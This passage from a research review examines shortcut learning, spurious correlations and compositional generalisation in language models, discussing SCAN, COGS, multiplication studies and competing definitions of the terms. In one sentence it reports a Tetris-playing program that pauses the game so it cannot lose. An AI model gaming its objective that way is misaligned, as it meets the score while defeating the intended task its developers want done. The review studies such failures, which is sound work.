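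The method also gave net gains on two other open models, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, and on three other medical datasets. In one dataset, the spurious clue to drug use was a mention of alcohol or smoking. Removing these mentions changed 31.7% of the original answers and 16.8% of the corrected ones. Sakib and colleagues haven't tested models with more than 8 billion parameters or tasks outside medicine.

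Most of Llama's sensitivity to gender remained. The share of answers that changed with the gender word fell from 25.1% to 21.5% overall and from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension, but it rose for two of the 16 diseases.

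## Do shortcuts explain failures to recombine known parts?

Debiasing is meant to help models that are misled by a spurious feature, so it may not help a model that fails because it can't combine familiar parts in a new way. Some researchers attribute this failure to shortcuts too, but the evidence is much weaker than it is for the word-overlap shortcut in HANS.

### The phrase book

The strict sense of systematic generalisation goes back to Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), who observed in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that no native English speaker knows how to say that John loves the girl but not how to say that the girl loves John. Someone who learned English from an enormous phrase book could easily have one ability without the other, because one can learn any entry without learning the rest.

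Their explanation is that speakers build sentences from parts. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and "loves" takes a noun phrase on each side, then anyone who has mastered the grammar must accept both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John". Each word also has to contribute roughly the same meaning wherever it occurs. Idioms are the exception, since knowing "kicked" and "bucket" doesn't help much with "kicked the bucket".

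Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the mind's general structure can't be that of a connectionist network, a network of simple units whose connections adjust to the statistics of its experience. Today's language models are networks of this broad type, so the argument still matters to people who build them.

The standard concerns how abilities are connected, which a test score doesn't measure directly. A phrase book containing every test sentence would score 100%. Even a high score on combinations left out of training doesn't meet the standard if the remaining errors look like gaps in a phrase book. Fodor and Pylyshyn also distinguish systematicity from productivity, the ability to handle sentences of any length. They admit that productivity is more open to dispute.

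### SCAN and COGS

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a test of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each paired with a sequence of actions. "Jump" means JUMP, and "walk twice" means WALK WALK. A network that has learned both should translate "jump twice" as JUMP JUMP.

They tried 180 versions of the recurrent network, an older design that reads and writes one word at a time. When they split the commands at random into training and test sets, the best version got 99.8% of the test commands right, and one network got about 93% right after training on 4% of the commands. They then trained the networks on the single command "jump" and on every combination of "walk", "run" and "look". The best version got 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. When they did the same with "turn left", the best version got 90.3%. In another test, the training commands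 required at most 22 actions and the test commands required 24 to 48. The best score was 20.8%.

Even the success with "turn left" wasn't strictly systematic. In a typical run, the network made 45 errors, all on commands that joined plain "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. It could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left", which a person who understood the first command would be unlikely to get wrong.

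*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN, a very small language, doesn't necessarily test strong generalisation. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), Lake and Baroni criticised their own first tests and helped design new ones that rearranged familiar words, as in "jump around right", but still found that the networks didn't learn to generalise compositionally.

*COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) uses sentences closer to ordinary English. The model has to translate each sentence into a logical formula that represents its meaning. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the formula represents an eating event, with the hedgehog as the eater and the cake as the thing eaten. In training, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject, but the test uses it as an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog".

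They trained two kinds of recurrent network and a small Transformer, the design behind BERT and today's chatbots. All three scored between 96% and 99% on the ordinary test. On 21 kinds of new combination, the Transformer averaged 35% and the recurrent networks 32% and 16%. Nearly all the successes involved a familiar word in a familiar structure. When the structure itself was new, accuracy was at or near zero. For example, the models had seen phrases like "the cake on the plate" only as objects, and they failed on "The cake on the table burned".

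These scores probably exaggerate how badly models fail to understand sentences. *ReCOGS* (2023) finds that three incidental details in how COGS writes its formulas strongly affect the results, so some models may have had more trouble with the notation than with the meaning.

### Newer models on the same tests

Those networks were trained only on the benchmark. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) used two models already trained on a large amount of text, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Fu and Liu first fine-tuned each model to imitate correct outputs, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for its final answer. One of the two versions of the reward gave partial credit for the right actions or the right overall pattern. The table gives each model's score after fine-tuning and the higher of its two scores after reinforcement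 learning.

| Test | Best early network | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer sequences | 20.8% | 11.9% → 23.4% | 18.4% → 22.7% |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 90.3% | 69.0% → 71.5% | 78.1% → 79.1% |
| COGS | 35% | 81.1% → 83.9% | 82.1% → 83.2% |

The improvement on COGS is large, but part of that test is no longer new to a pretrained model, whose training data presumably includes words like "hedgehog" in every grammatical role. On SCAN, models with billions of weights did about as well on longer sequences as a tiny network from 2017, and worse on the "turn left" test.

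The low score on longer sequences is partly due to strict marking. After reinforcement learning with partial credit, Llama got 92% of the positions in the action pattern right but only 23% of whole sequences. Reinforcement learning also seems to have taught the models little new. Fu and Liu sampled ten answers to each question, and at least one was right for 23.8% of questions before reinforcement learning and 24.4% after. Mostly, the training made the models more likely to give right answers that they could already produce.

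Specialised systems do much better. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) reports that many score almost perfectly on SCAN and COGS, but that they need extra training data or drastic design changes that nobody has shown to work beyond such benchmarks. *CompoST* (2025) describes the difficulty as consistent across architectures, including large Transformers, though the evidence it cites comes from BERT and older kinds of network. Fu and Liu's models are small by 2026 standards, so their scores are a poor guide to what frontier systems can do.

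### Long multiplication

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known attempt to explain such failures by shortcuts. It covers arithmetic, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list, and proposes that language models match fragments of computations they saw in training instead of carrying out the procedure.

To multiply 7 by 49, one computes 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6, then computes 7 × 4 + 6 = 34, which gives 343. Dziri and colleagues draw these steps as a graph, with an arrow from each number to the numbers computed from it. A fragment is a number in the graph together with everything used to compute it. The problem 7 × 39 also begins with 7 × 9 = 63, so a model trained on it has already seen part of the computation for 7 × 49.

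Some matching of this kind is harmless. People who do long multiplication have also memorised facts such as 7 × 9 = 63, which they combine by rule. Matching becomes a shortcut only if the model also recalls the combinations instead of applying the rule, and so fails on unfamiliar sequences of steps.

When Dziri and colleagues asked the early 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 to multiply two three-digit numbers, ChatGPT got 55% right and GPT-4 got 59%. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. Each number had at most four digits, and the product of the two digit counts was at most nine, so three digits by three was included but three by four was not. The model was accurate on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. When trained to write out every step, it was nearly perfect on familiar sizes but failed completely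 on larger ones. Continuing to train long after the scores had levelled off didn't help either, and cost $50,000 for one version and $40,000 for the other.

Larger problems also leave more room for mistakes. If a model gets each step wrong with probability ε, and its errors are independent and never cancel out, the probability that it gets all n steps right is

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.05, this is 60% for ten steps and 21% for thirty. Dziri and colleagues prove more general versions of this result and offer it as a second explanation of the failures. A pupil who understood the method perfectly but made careless mistakes would show the same decline, so a fall in accuracy as problems get larger isn't by itself evidence of shortcuts.

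The sharpness of the drop is better evidence. Suppose a model solves 99% of problems that need nine one-digit multiplications. If mistakes simply accumulated, it should still solve about 98.7% of problems that need twelve. A collapse just beyond the trained sizes must have some other cause. Fragment matching would explain it, but so would an inability to handle numbers and outputs longer than any in training.

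### What the fragments show

Dziri and colleagues found that fragments from problems the model solved correctly occurred more often in the training data than fragments from problems it got wrong. This is their most direct evidence for pattern matching, and they take it as a sign that such matching "may be the cause" of right answers. They compared fragments of the same depth, so the difference isn't just due to the number of steps.

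The way the paper counts matching fragments could completely undermine this evidence. The paper first says the count covers the computations needed to solve each problem, but its formal definition uses the computations the model wrote down. If the model wrote that 7 × 9 is 62, that step could never match a correct training example. Problems with wrong answers would then have fewer matching fragments even if the model never relied on matching. Counting the correct computations instead would make the comparison fairer, but common fragments might still be easier ones.

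The study also has a test in which Dziri and colleagues predicted surface patterns from the mathematics. They used relative information gain, the share of the uncertainty about one part of the answer that disappears when one knows some part of the question:

(H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y).

H is entropy, Y is a digit of the product, and X is a set of digits from the two numbers being multiplied. The last digits of the two numbers determine the last digit of the product, so if X is those two digits, the gain for that digit is 1, the highest possible value. For example, 47 × 83 = 3901 ends in 1 because 7 × 3 = 21. The first digits of the two numbers also make the first digit of the product much easier to predict. Dziri and colleagues predicted that models would learn these patterns, and found that they did, even when the full answer was wrong.

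But a careless pupil would show much the same pattern, because the last digit is the easiest to compute and a slip in the middle of the calculation seldom changes the first. The rule for the last digit also isn't spurious, since it is true of every multiplication.

When the model multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, a size missing from the training, 82.3% of its correct answers followed written steps that contained at least one error. This makes it less likely that the model was calculating faithfully. Dziri and colleagues suggest that it may have remembered the products from pretraining, which would be a shortcut based on whole problems rather than fragments.

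The suggestion that Transformers may be inherently limited in such tasks now looks too strong. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) found that a Transformer trained to carry out the intermediate steps internally had learned the links between distant digits that multiplication requires. The paper attributes the usual failure to standard training, which doesn't encourage these links. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) instead attributes it to writing numbers as a single line of digits. When the partial products are laid out in two dimensions, each step depends only on its neighbours, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. Neither explanation requires a misleading feature in the training data.

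### When the data leave the rule open

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that when several rules do equally well on the ordinary test, training often doesn't determine which one a model learns.

In SCAN, for example, if "jump" only ever appears alone in training, nothing in the data shows that it combines with "twice" as "walk" does. Lake and Baroni concede that a network may be unable to work this out from the isolated word, so they added some combinations with "jump" to the training set. The best network got 38.3% of the other combinations right when eight were added, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. Lack of evidence was therefore part of the problem, but a person would presumably need far fewer than 32 examples.

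Underspecification predicts that copies of a model trained on the same data will perform similarly on ordinary tests but differently on new combinations. The shortcut explanation doesn't predict this by itself, because every copy has the same shortcut available. Kim and Linzen trained each network five times, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Scores barely varied on the ordinary test but had a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points on the new combinations. However, every copy scored close to zero on most of the new structures. Underspecification doesn't explain this shared failure, which suggests that the networks' design or training favours a wrong rule.

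### When training never rewards recombination

A network may also fail to recombine parts because nothing in its training rewarded doing so. In their SCAN paper, Lake and Baroni suggested exposing a network to many small learning problems with similar rules and judging it on new ones. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning to learn. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) reports that a network optimised for its compositional skills can be as systematic as people. The network has a standard design, and it was the only one of the seven models compared that was both systematic and flexible enough to resemble human learners.

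*A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.6% on SCAN for a system trained only on randomly generated grammars. That figure isn't comparable with the others because the system is given a specification of SCAN's grammar, which an ordinary network has to infer.

This explanation predicts that an ordinary network will recombine known parts once its training requires it to. It also predicts that a model can fail when no spurious feature is involved, for instance when it uses a necessary feature but has never learned how that feature interacts with the rest of the sentence.

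The success of meta-learning is still compatible with the shortcut explanation. If the grammar keeps changing, an association that holds in one grammar is useless in the next, so the training removes shortcuts as well as rewarding recombination. An experiment could separate these two effects by varying the grammar while keeping one misleading association constant. If the network still failed wherever that association led to the wrong answer, shortcuts would be part of the explanation.

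### When the right answer is unlikely text

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) traces many errors of large language models to their being trained to predict the next word. A model trained to produce likely text should do worse when the right answer is unlikely text, even if the procedure for finding it is the same.

One of its tasks is rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whether the message is "the doctor paid the actor" or "actor the paid doctor the", but a language model should do better on the first. Its wrong answers should also tend to be common text. The shortcut explanation ties errors to a feature of the question, whereas here the cause is how common the answer is.

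Fu and Liu's results fit this. For wrong answers on two other benchmarks, CFQ and GeoQuery, they counted how often each run of three tokens occurred in the training outputs, leaving out runs that also appeared in the right answer. The runs in the fine-tuned models' errors were more common than those in the errors of models trained with reinforcement learning. But of the two reinforcement-learning versions, the one whose errors contained rarer runs was no more accurate, so copying less doesn't guarantee better answers.

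The contrast between "turn left" and "jump" may have a similar cause. Each command appeared only on its own in the relevant training set. But the network had often produced the action for a left turn within longer sequences, such as the one for "walk left", while it had only produced JUMP on its own. Lake and Baroni give this explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because "turn" and "left" also occurred separately in other commands, so the input was more familiar too.

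### Is "shortcut" just another name for the failure?

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut partly by its failure on unfamiliar data, so citing a shortcut may not explain that failure. Suppose a network gets 99.8% of ordinary SCAN commands right but fails on "jump twice", and someone explains that it must have learned a shortcut. By that definition, they have only restated that what the network learned works on ordinary commands and fails on others. The same answer would fit every failure of this kind, so no result could count against it.

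This objection applies to the word "shortcut" on its own, but not to every explanation that uses it. For example, the claim that the network treats "jump" as a complete command describes a specific rule and could be false. To test such a claim, researchers should name the feature before they see the errors, change it without changing anything else, and predict which cases the model will get right and wrong. The work on word overlap comes close to meeting this standard, since McCoy and colleagues chose their three rules in advance and *UNMASK* later edited the overlap out of real sentences.

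By this standard, the best evidence for a shortcut in recombination is a small experiment on SCAN's longer sequences. No training command had needed more than 22 actions, so the networks might have learned to stop too soon. Lake and Baroni tested this by preventing them from stopping before the correct length. One network's score rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, so early stopping explained a large part of its failure. It explained only a small part of another's, whose score rose from 13.8% to 23.6%. Kim and Linzen found that 90.3% of errors on deeply nested sentences were answers that ended too early, but they didn't test what happened when early stopping was prevented.

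Adding combinations with "jump" to the training set is also an ambiguous intervention, because it both breaks the association and gives the network practice with such combinations. The rule that "jump" always stands alone can't be the whole explanation, because eight counterexamples made it false of the training set and the network still failed on most of the other combinations.

*ReCOGS* meets much of the standard, since it identifies particular details of the notation and measures their effect. Its results are evidence against treating a low COGS score as simply a failure to recombine meanings, but they don't reveal a shortcut. The meta-learning experiments change the training in the way their explanation requires and get the predicted improvement, but someone who blames shortcuts would expect the same result.

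Dziri and colleagues only partly meet the standard. They named both fragment matching and the digit patterns in advance, and predicted which digits the models would get right. But they didn't change how often any fragment occurred in training, and they acknowledge that without access to the models' internals they could establish only correlations. Fu and Liu changed the training method but not the frequency of the fragments.

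In the missing experiment, which is fairly simple, researchers would train one model on data that contains a chosen sequence of steps, such as a carry of 6 followed by 7 × 4, and another on equally hard problems that don't contain it. Both training sets would still include the carry and the one-digit product separately. If the second model failed mainly on new problems that need the omitted sequence, it would be matching fragments. If it did as well as the first, it would have learned to join the steps by rule, at least for that sequence.

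## One phenomenon or several?

Geirhos and colleagues think that many failures of deep learning are related, and they hope the idea of a shortcut can explain them together, as Newton's law of gravitation explained the tides, the orbits of the planets and falling objects. A vision model doesn't recognise a cow on a beach, a language model reacts to the word "not", and a program that plays Tetris pauses the game so that it can't lose. In each case, training has produced an unintended way of scoring well. Geirhos and colleagues see the same thing in animals, such as rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by colour but were smelling the paint.

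Their argument has three premises:

1. Datasets contain shortcut opportunities, which are features that predict the label but aren't the ones the designer had in mind. Many of these are natural (cows do usually stand on grass), so collecting more data rarely removes them.
2. Training settles on a few features that are good enough for the data and neglects the rest of the evidence.
3. A model that depends on those features does well while they are present and fails unexpectedly when they change.

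The second premise is too strong as a general rule. Shinoda and colleagues' question-answering models learned several shortcuts at once, and Srikanth and Rudinger's NLI model used the premise even though the hypothesis alone was often enough to predict the answer. Geirhos and colleagues are more careful about the conclusion, saying that shortcuts explain some but not all unfair decisions by algorithms.

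Du, He and colleagues (2022; journal version 2024), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, make a similar case for language models, mainly those with fewer than a billion parameters. In their account, the problem starts with crowdworkers, who tend to write an entailed hypothesis by deleting words from the premise, so word overlap between the two becomes correlated with entailment. A model trained on this data then uses overlap as a shortcut, and its accuracy falls on data without that correlation.

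This is a good argument that the phenomena are connected, but not that they are the same. A virus, an infection and a fever also form a causal chain, but a doctor who used the words interchangeably would make mistakes. Yet Du and colleagues list "superficial correlations" and "learning bias" among the other names for shortcut learning.

A model can represent a feature without relying on it, and the two are sometimes confused. *Learning Shortcuts* (Bihani and Rayz, 2024) reports that debiasing can encode more bias in a model's internal representations, and adds that this creates "newer shortcuts to deal with". But most of the debiased models that Mendelson and Belinkov studied represented word overlap more clearly than ordinary models did, and were also better at judging sentence pairs where overlap is misleading.

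### What unity would require

The terms would belong together if what they describe had a common cause, test or remedy. A common cause would be the best evidence, and the survey by Du and colleagues gives some support for one. When researchers prompted RoBERTa-large without fine-tuning it, the model was fairly robust to the overlap rule, but the more labelled data they then fine-tuned it on, the more it followed the rule. This suggests that the model learned the shortcut from the labelled data. But Du and colleagues also list the model and the training procedure as causes, and they cite a comparison in which RoBERTa-base did about 20% better than BERT-base on HANS.

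No single test detects spurious features, shortcuts and prediction bias. In natural language inference, hiding the premise can reveal a spurious feature in a dataset, but it doesn't show whether a model that sees both the premise and the hypothesis uses that feature. A model's response to an empty question can show that it favours one answer, without providing evidence about any dataset.

No single remedy works for everything, either. Calibration can correct a general bias towards "entailment", but not a tendency to predict "entailment" only when the words match. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tries to bring several lines of research together by comparing their correction methods when data is scarce and spurious correlations are strong. Even if one method performed best throughout, this would be weak evidence of a common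 cause, because some remedies, such as better pretraining, help with almost everything. According to Du and colleagues, RoBERTa-base with ordinary fine-tuning can do better on HANS than BERT-base with debiasing.

### Where the chain can break

A model may ignore a spurious feature. In the task with the stars and moons, location predicts the label perfectly, but a convolutional network can't use it. Similarly, three of the patterns that *UNMASK* found in MultiNLI affected BERT but not RoBERTa. A spurious feature therefore differs from a shortcut, because it is in the data whether or not a model uses it. Geirhos and colleagues allow for this difference by calling such a feature only an opportunity for a shortcut.

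People may show the same performance gap as a model. On SQuAD, long answers lowered people's accuracy about as much as BERT-base's. This could be because the questions are harder or because people and BERT take the same shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues cite evidence that people recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, although missing surroundings affect people's answers much less than a network's. BERT has a "prediction bias" if the term means the gap, but the gap doesn't establish whether BERT has one in Mikula and colleagues' sense, which is reliance on a feature.

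A model can also favour one answer when no feature of the input explains why. GPT-3, for example, preferred labels whose names were common in its training text. Du and colleagues include this bias in their survey of shortcuts, but it isn't a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' sense, because a shortcut has to succeed on ordinary test data and this preference lowered GPT-3's score there.

It's clearer to treat label bias and shortcuts as different things. Favouring common words could be called a shortcut because it helps GPT-3 predict web text, which is what OpenAI trained it to do. But by that definition, any tendency that a model carries over from pretraining to a task it doesn't suit would count as a shortcut.

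The word "not" predicts contradiction in SNLI but doesn't always indicate it, so it is a spurious feature by the statistical definition. But a model that interprets "not" together with the words around it is right to use it, and isn't taking a shortcut. The image classifier that mistook a cat with an elephant's skin for an elephant, on the other hand, was taking a shortcut with a relevant feature. Using a spurious feature is therefore not the same as taking a shortcut, because whether a rule is a shortcut depends on what else the model takes into account. Eisenstein's causal definition doesn't count "not" as spurious, which resolves the first case but not the second. According to Bihani and Rayz, most research doesn't distinguish spurious words from genuine ones.

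Finally, a model can do better on unfamiliar data while the gap widens between its scores where a shortcut works and where it fails. This happened when Mikula and colleagues used confidence regularisation to reduce a model's reliance on word distance, though they trained the model only once. In a milder case described by Du and colleagues, GPT-3 prompted with a few examples did slightly worse than BERT and RoBERTa on ordinary tests but better on HANS and PAWS in most settings. It still did much worse on the HANS pairs where the overlap rule fails than on those where it works.

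The terms don't conflict in either case, because the two measurements are of different things. A score on unfamiliar data reflects everything the model can do, so it can rise even if the model relies on the feature as much as before.

### What a defender of unity can say

Someone who thinks these are one phenomenon can accept all these cases. They can agree that a feature, a rule and a gap are different things and still claim that one process connects them. Several rules fit the training data, and the model learns the one that is easiest for it. This account is compatible with features that a model ignores and gaps that have other causes, just as the germ theory of disease is compatible with viruses that don't cause an infection and fevers that have other causes.

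A common theory would also be useful in practice. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* that research is fragmented because different groups use different terms, which holds back the whole field. They propose a formal definition of shortcuts to connect the terms. Without such a connection, a researcher who knows only the literature on "group robustness" may miss a method published under "shortcut learning".

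This reply works well for word overlap because every link has evidence, though some of that evidence has other possible explanations. McCoy and colleagues counted how rarely the training data contradicts the rule, fine-tuning on more labelled data strengthened it, and *UNMASK* found that models became less confident of entailment when overlap was edited out.

Shortcut learning works less well as a general theory. Geirhos and colleagues write that networks "always learn the easiest possible solution", and that ease depends on the architecture, the data, the loss function and the optimisation method. If the only evidence that a rule was easy is that the network learned it, the theory fits every result. Newton's law of gravitation, by contrast, allows astronomers to calculate an orbit before they observe it. The closest equivalent here is description length, which researchers can measure separately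 from the network's preferences. It predicted most but not all of the preferences that Shinoda and colleagues found.

One mechanism probably causes many related failures, but it doesn't explain every bias towards a particular answer or every gap in accuracy. Nor is it a reason to use "spurious feature", "shortcut" and "prediction bias" interchangeably.

### Four reasons to object to a correlation

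Researchers don't agree about what is wrong with a spurious correlation. Bell and Wang searched for papers that used the terms "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" or "shortcut" and found 713. They read a random sample of 200, kept the 49 that were relevant, and added 16 that other papers often cited. Bell and Wang each coded these 65 papers by the reasons given for objecting to a correlation, then agreed on a common list. In the version of their review published in 2026, they applied the list to the rest of the 713 papers. They found 222 more relevant papers, for a total of 287, and didn't need to add a category.

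They call the four reasons "pragmatic frames". A paper could use more than one:

| Frame | What a model should use | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | Correlations that hold on new data | 126 (44%) |
| Relevance | Correlations relevant to the task | 104 (36%) |
| Harmfulness | Correlations that do no social or ethical harm | 80 (28%) |
| Human-likeness | Correlations that a person would use for the same task | 53 (18%) |

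Only 12 papers (4%) used a causal definition.

Sometimes all four frames agree. One model learned to predict pneumonia partly from a metal token that technicians place on the patient during a chest X-ray. The token's position and the rate of pneumonia both varied between hospitals. The token is irrelevant to the disease, the correlation fails at new hospitals, no doctor would use it, and a wrong diagnosis could harm someone.

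In other cases the frames conflict over a single feature. Online abuse is often directed at minorities, so comments that mention them are more likely to be toxic. Bell and Wang regard this correlation as real and stable, so it passes the test of generalisability. But a model that uses it will penalise people who innocently describe themselves as gay, so the correlation fails the test of harmfulness. Hair colour in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, is closer to the opposite case. About 95% of its blond people are women, and researchers object when a model uses gender to predict hair colour, although Bell and Wang doubt that this does significant harm.

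Human-likeness can also conflict with the other frames. A model might detect a disease from a real sign that no doctor has noticed, and few people would want it to stop using it. In language, a human-like habit can be a mistake. McKenna and colleagues cite evidence that people, like models, tend to accept an inference because they already believe its conclusion. But the truth of the conclusion is irrelevant to whether it follows from the premise.

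Bell and Wang point out that researchers who want correlations to generalise rarely say to which data. If a correlation had to hold in every possible dataset, all correlations would be spurious, because one can always imagine a dataset where it fails.

Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is rarely a property of the data itself and more often reflects what the developer or user wants. This is partly right, since two researchers who disagree about whether a feature is spurious may agree on every fact about the model. But once people have chosen the task and the conditions in which a model should work, it's a matter of fact whether "nobody" predicts contradiction in the training data and whether it still does in the cases they care about. The review is also evidence about how researchers justify their work in print, and those who mention both harm and poor generalisation may simply have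 two reasons to care about one problem.

### A formal definition

*The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of spurious correlations across machine learning. An earlier version, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), gives a formal definition. Every training example has a label y and a spurious attribute a, such as the background of a photograph, which is "non-predictive" of the label. A spurious correlation ⟨y, a⟩ is an association between the two in which the attribute maps to more than one label in the training set:

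φ: A → Y^K′, with 1 < K′ ≤ K.

Here A is the set of attributes, Y is the set of labels, K is the number of labels, and K′ is the number of labels that occur with the attribute. Each combination of label and attribute forms a group, so contradictions that contain "nobody" are one group and entailments that contain "nobody" are another.

The groups are the most useful part of the definition, because researchers can use them to measure the model's error on its worst group. The groups also let researchers compare examples with the same label, which helps to separate reliance from a leaning. Mikula and colleagues' procedure groups questions by the feature alone, so it can't make this distinction.

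An attribute that is correlated with the label in the training set does predict the label there. "Non-predictive" must therefore mean something else in this definition, presumably that the attribute has no proper bearing on the label. The definition thus assumes the judgement that Bell and Wang found researchers making in four different ways.

The condition that K′ be greater than 1 also excludes the most extreme cases. All but 13 of the pairs with "nobody" in SNLI's training data are contradictions. Without those 13, relying on the word would work even better in training, but K′ would be 1 and the correlation would no longer count as spurious. The condition also excludes the correlation in the stars and moons example, where each corner always has the same label. Counting the labels in all valid cases of the task, not just the training set, would solve this problem.

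Ye and colleagues define shortcuts as spurious correlations that models learn, whereas Geirhos and colleagues define them as a kind of decision rule. In the example of the cat with the elephant's skin, the classifier's rule is a shortcut for Geirhos and colleagues, but probably not for Ye and colleagues, because texture is relevant to what an animal is.

### The terms compared

The table uses "prediction bias" for the measured gap and lists reliance separately.

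| Term | What it is a property of | What establishes it | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset artefact | A dataset and the way people collected it | A feature-label association, with reason to blame the collection and not the language or the world | Collecting, filtering or rebalancing the data differently |
| Spurious feature | An input feature, relative to a dataset and a task | An association in the training data, and valid cases where it fails | Data in which the feature no longer predicts the label, or a narrower task |
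| Shortcut | A rule that a model has learned, relative to the intended task | Success on ordinary tests, and errors that someone predicted from the rule on other valid cases | Training that teaches the model a better rule |
| Reliance | A model's response to a feature | Edits that change the feature and little else, compared with their effect on the correct label | Training or steering that brings the two effects closer together |
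| Prediction bias | A model's results on two groups of examples | A difference in accuracy too large to be due to chance | Less reliance, but also easier questions in the worse group or more mistakes in the better one |
| Label bias | A model together with its prompt and answer options | A preference that remains when the input is empty or the options change places | Calibration, or averaging over different orders of the options |
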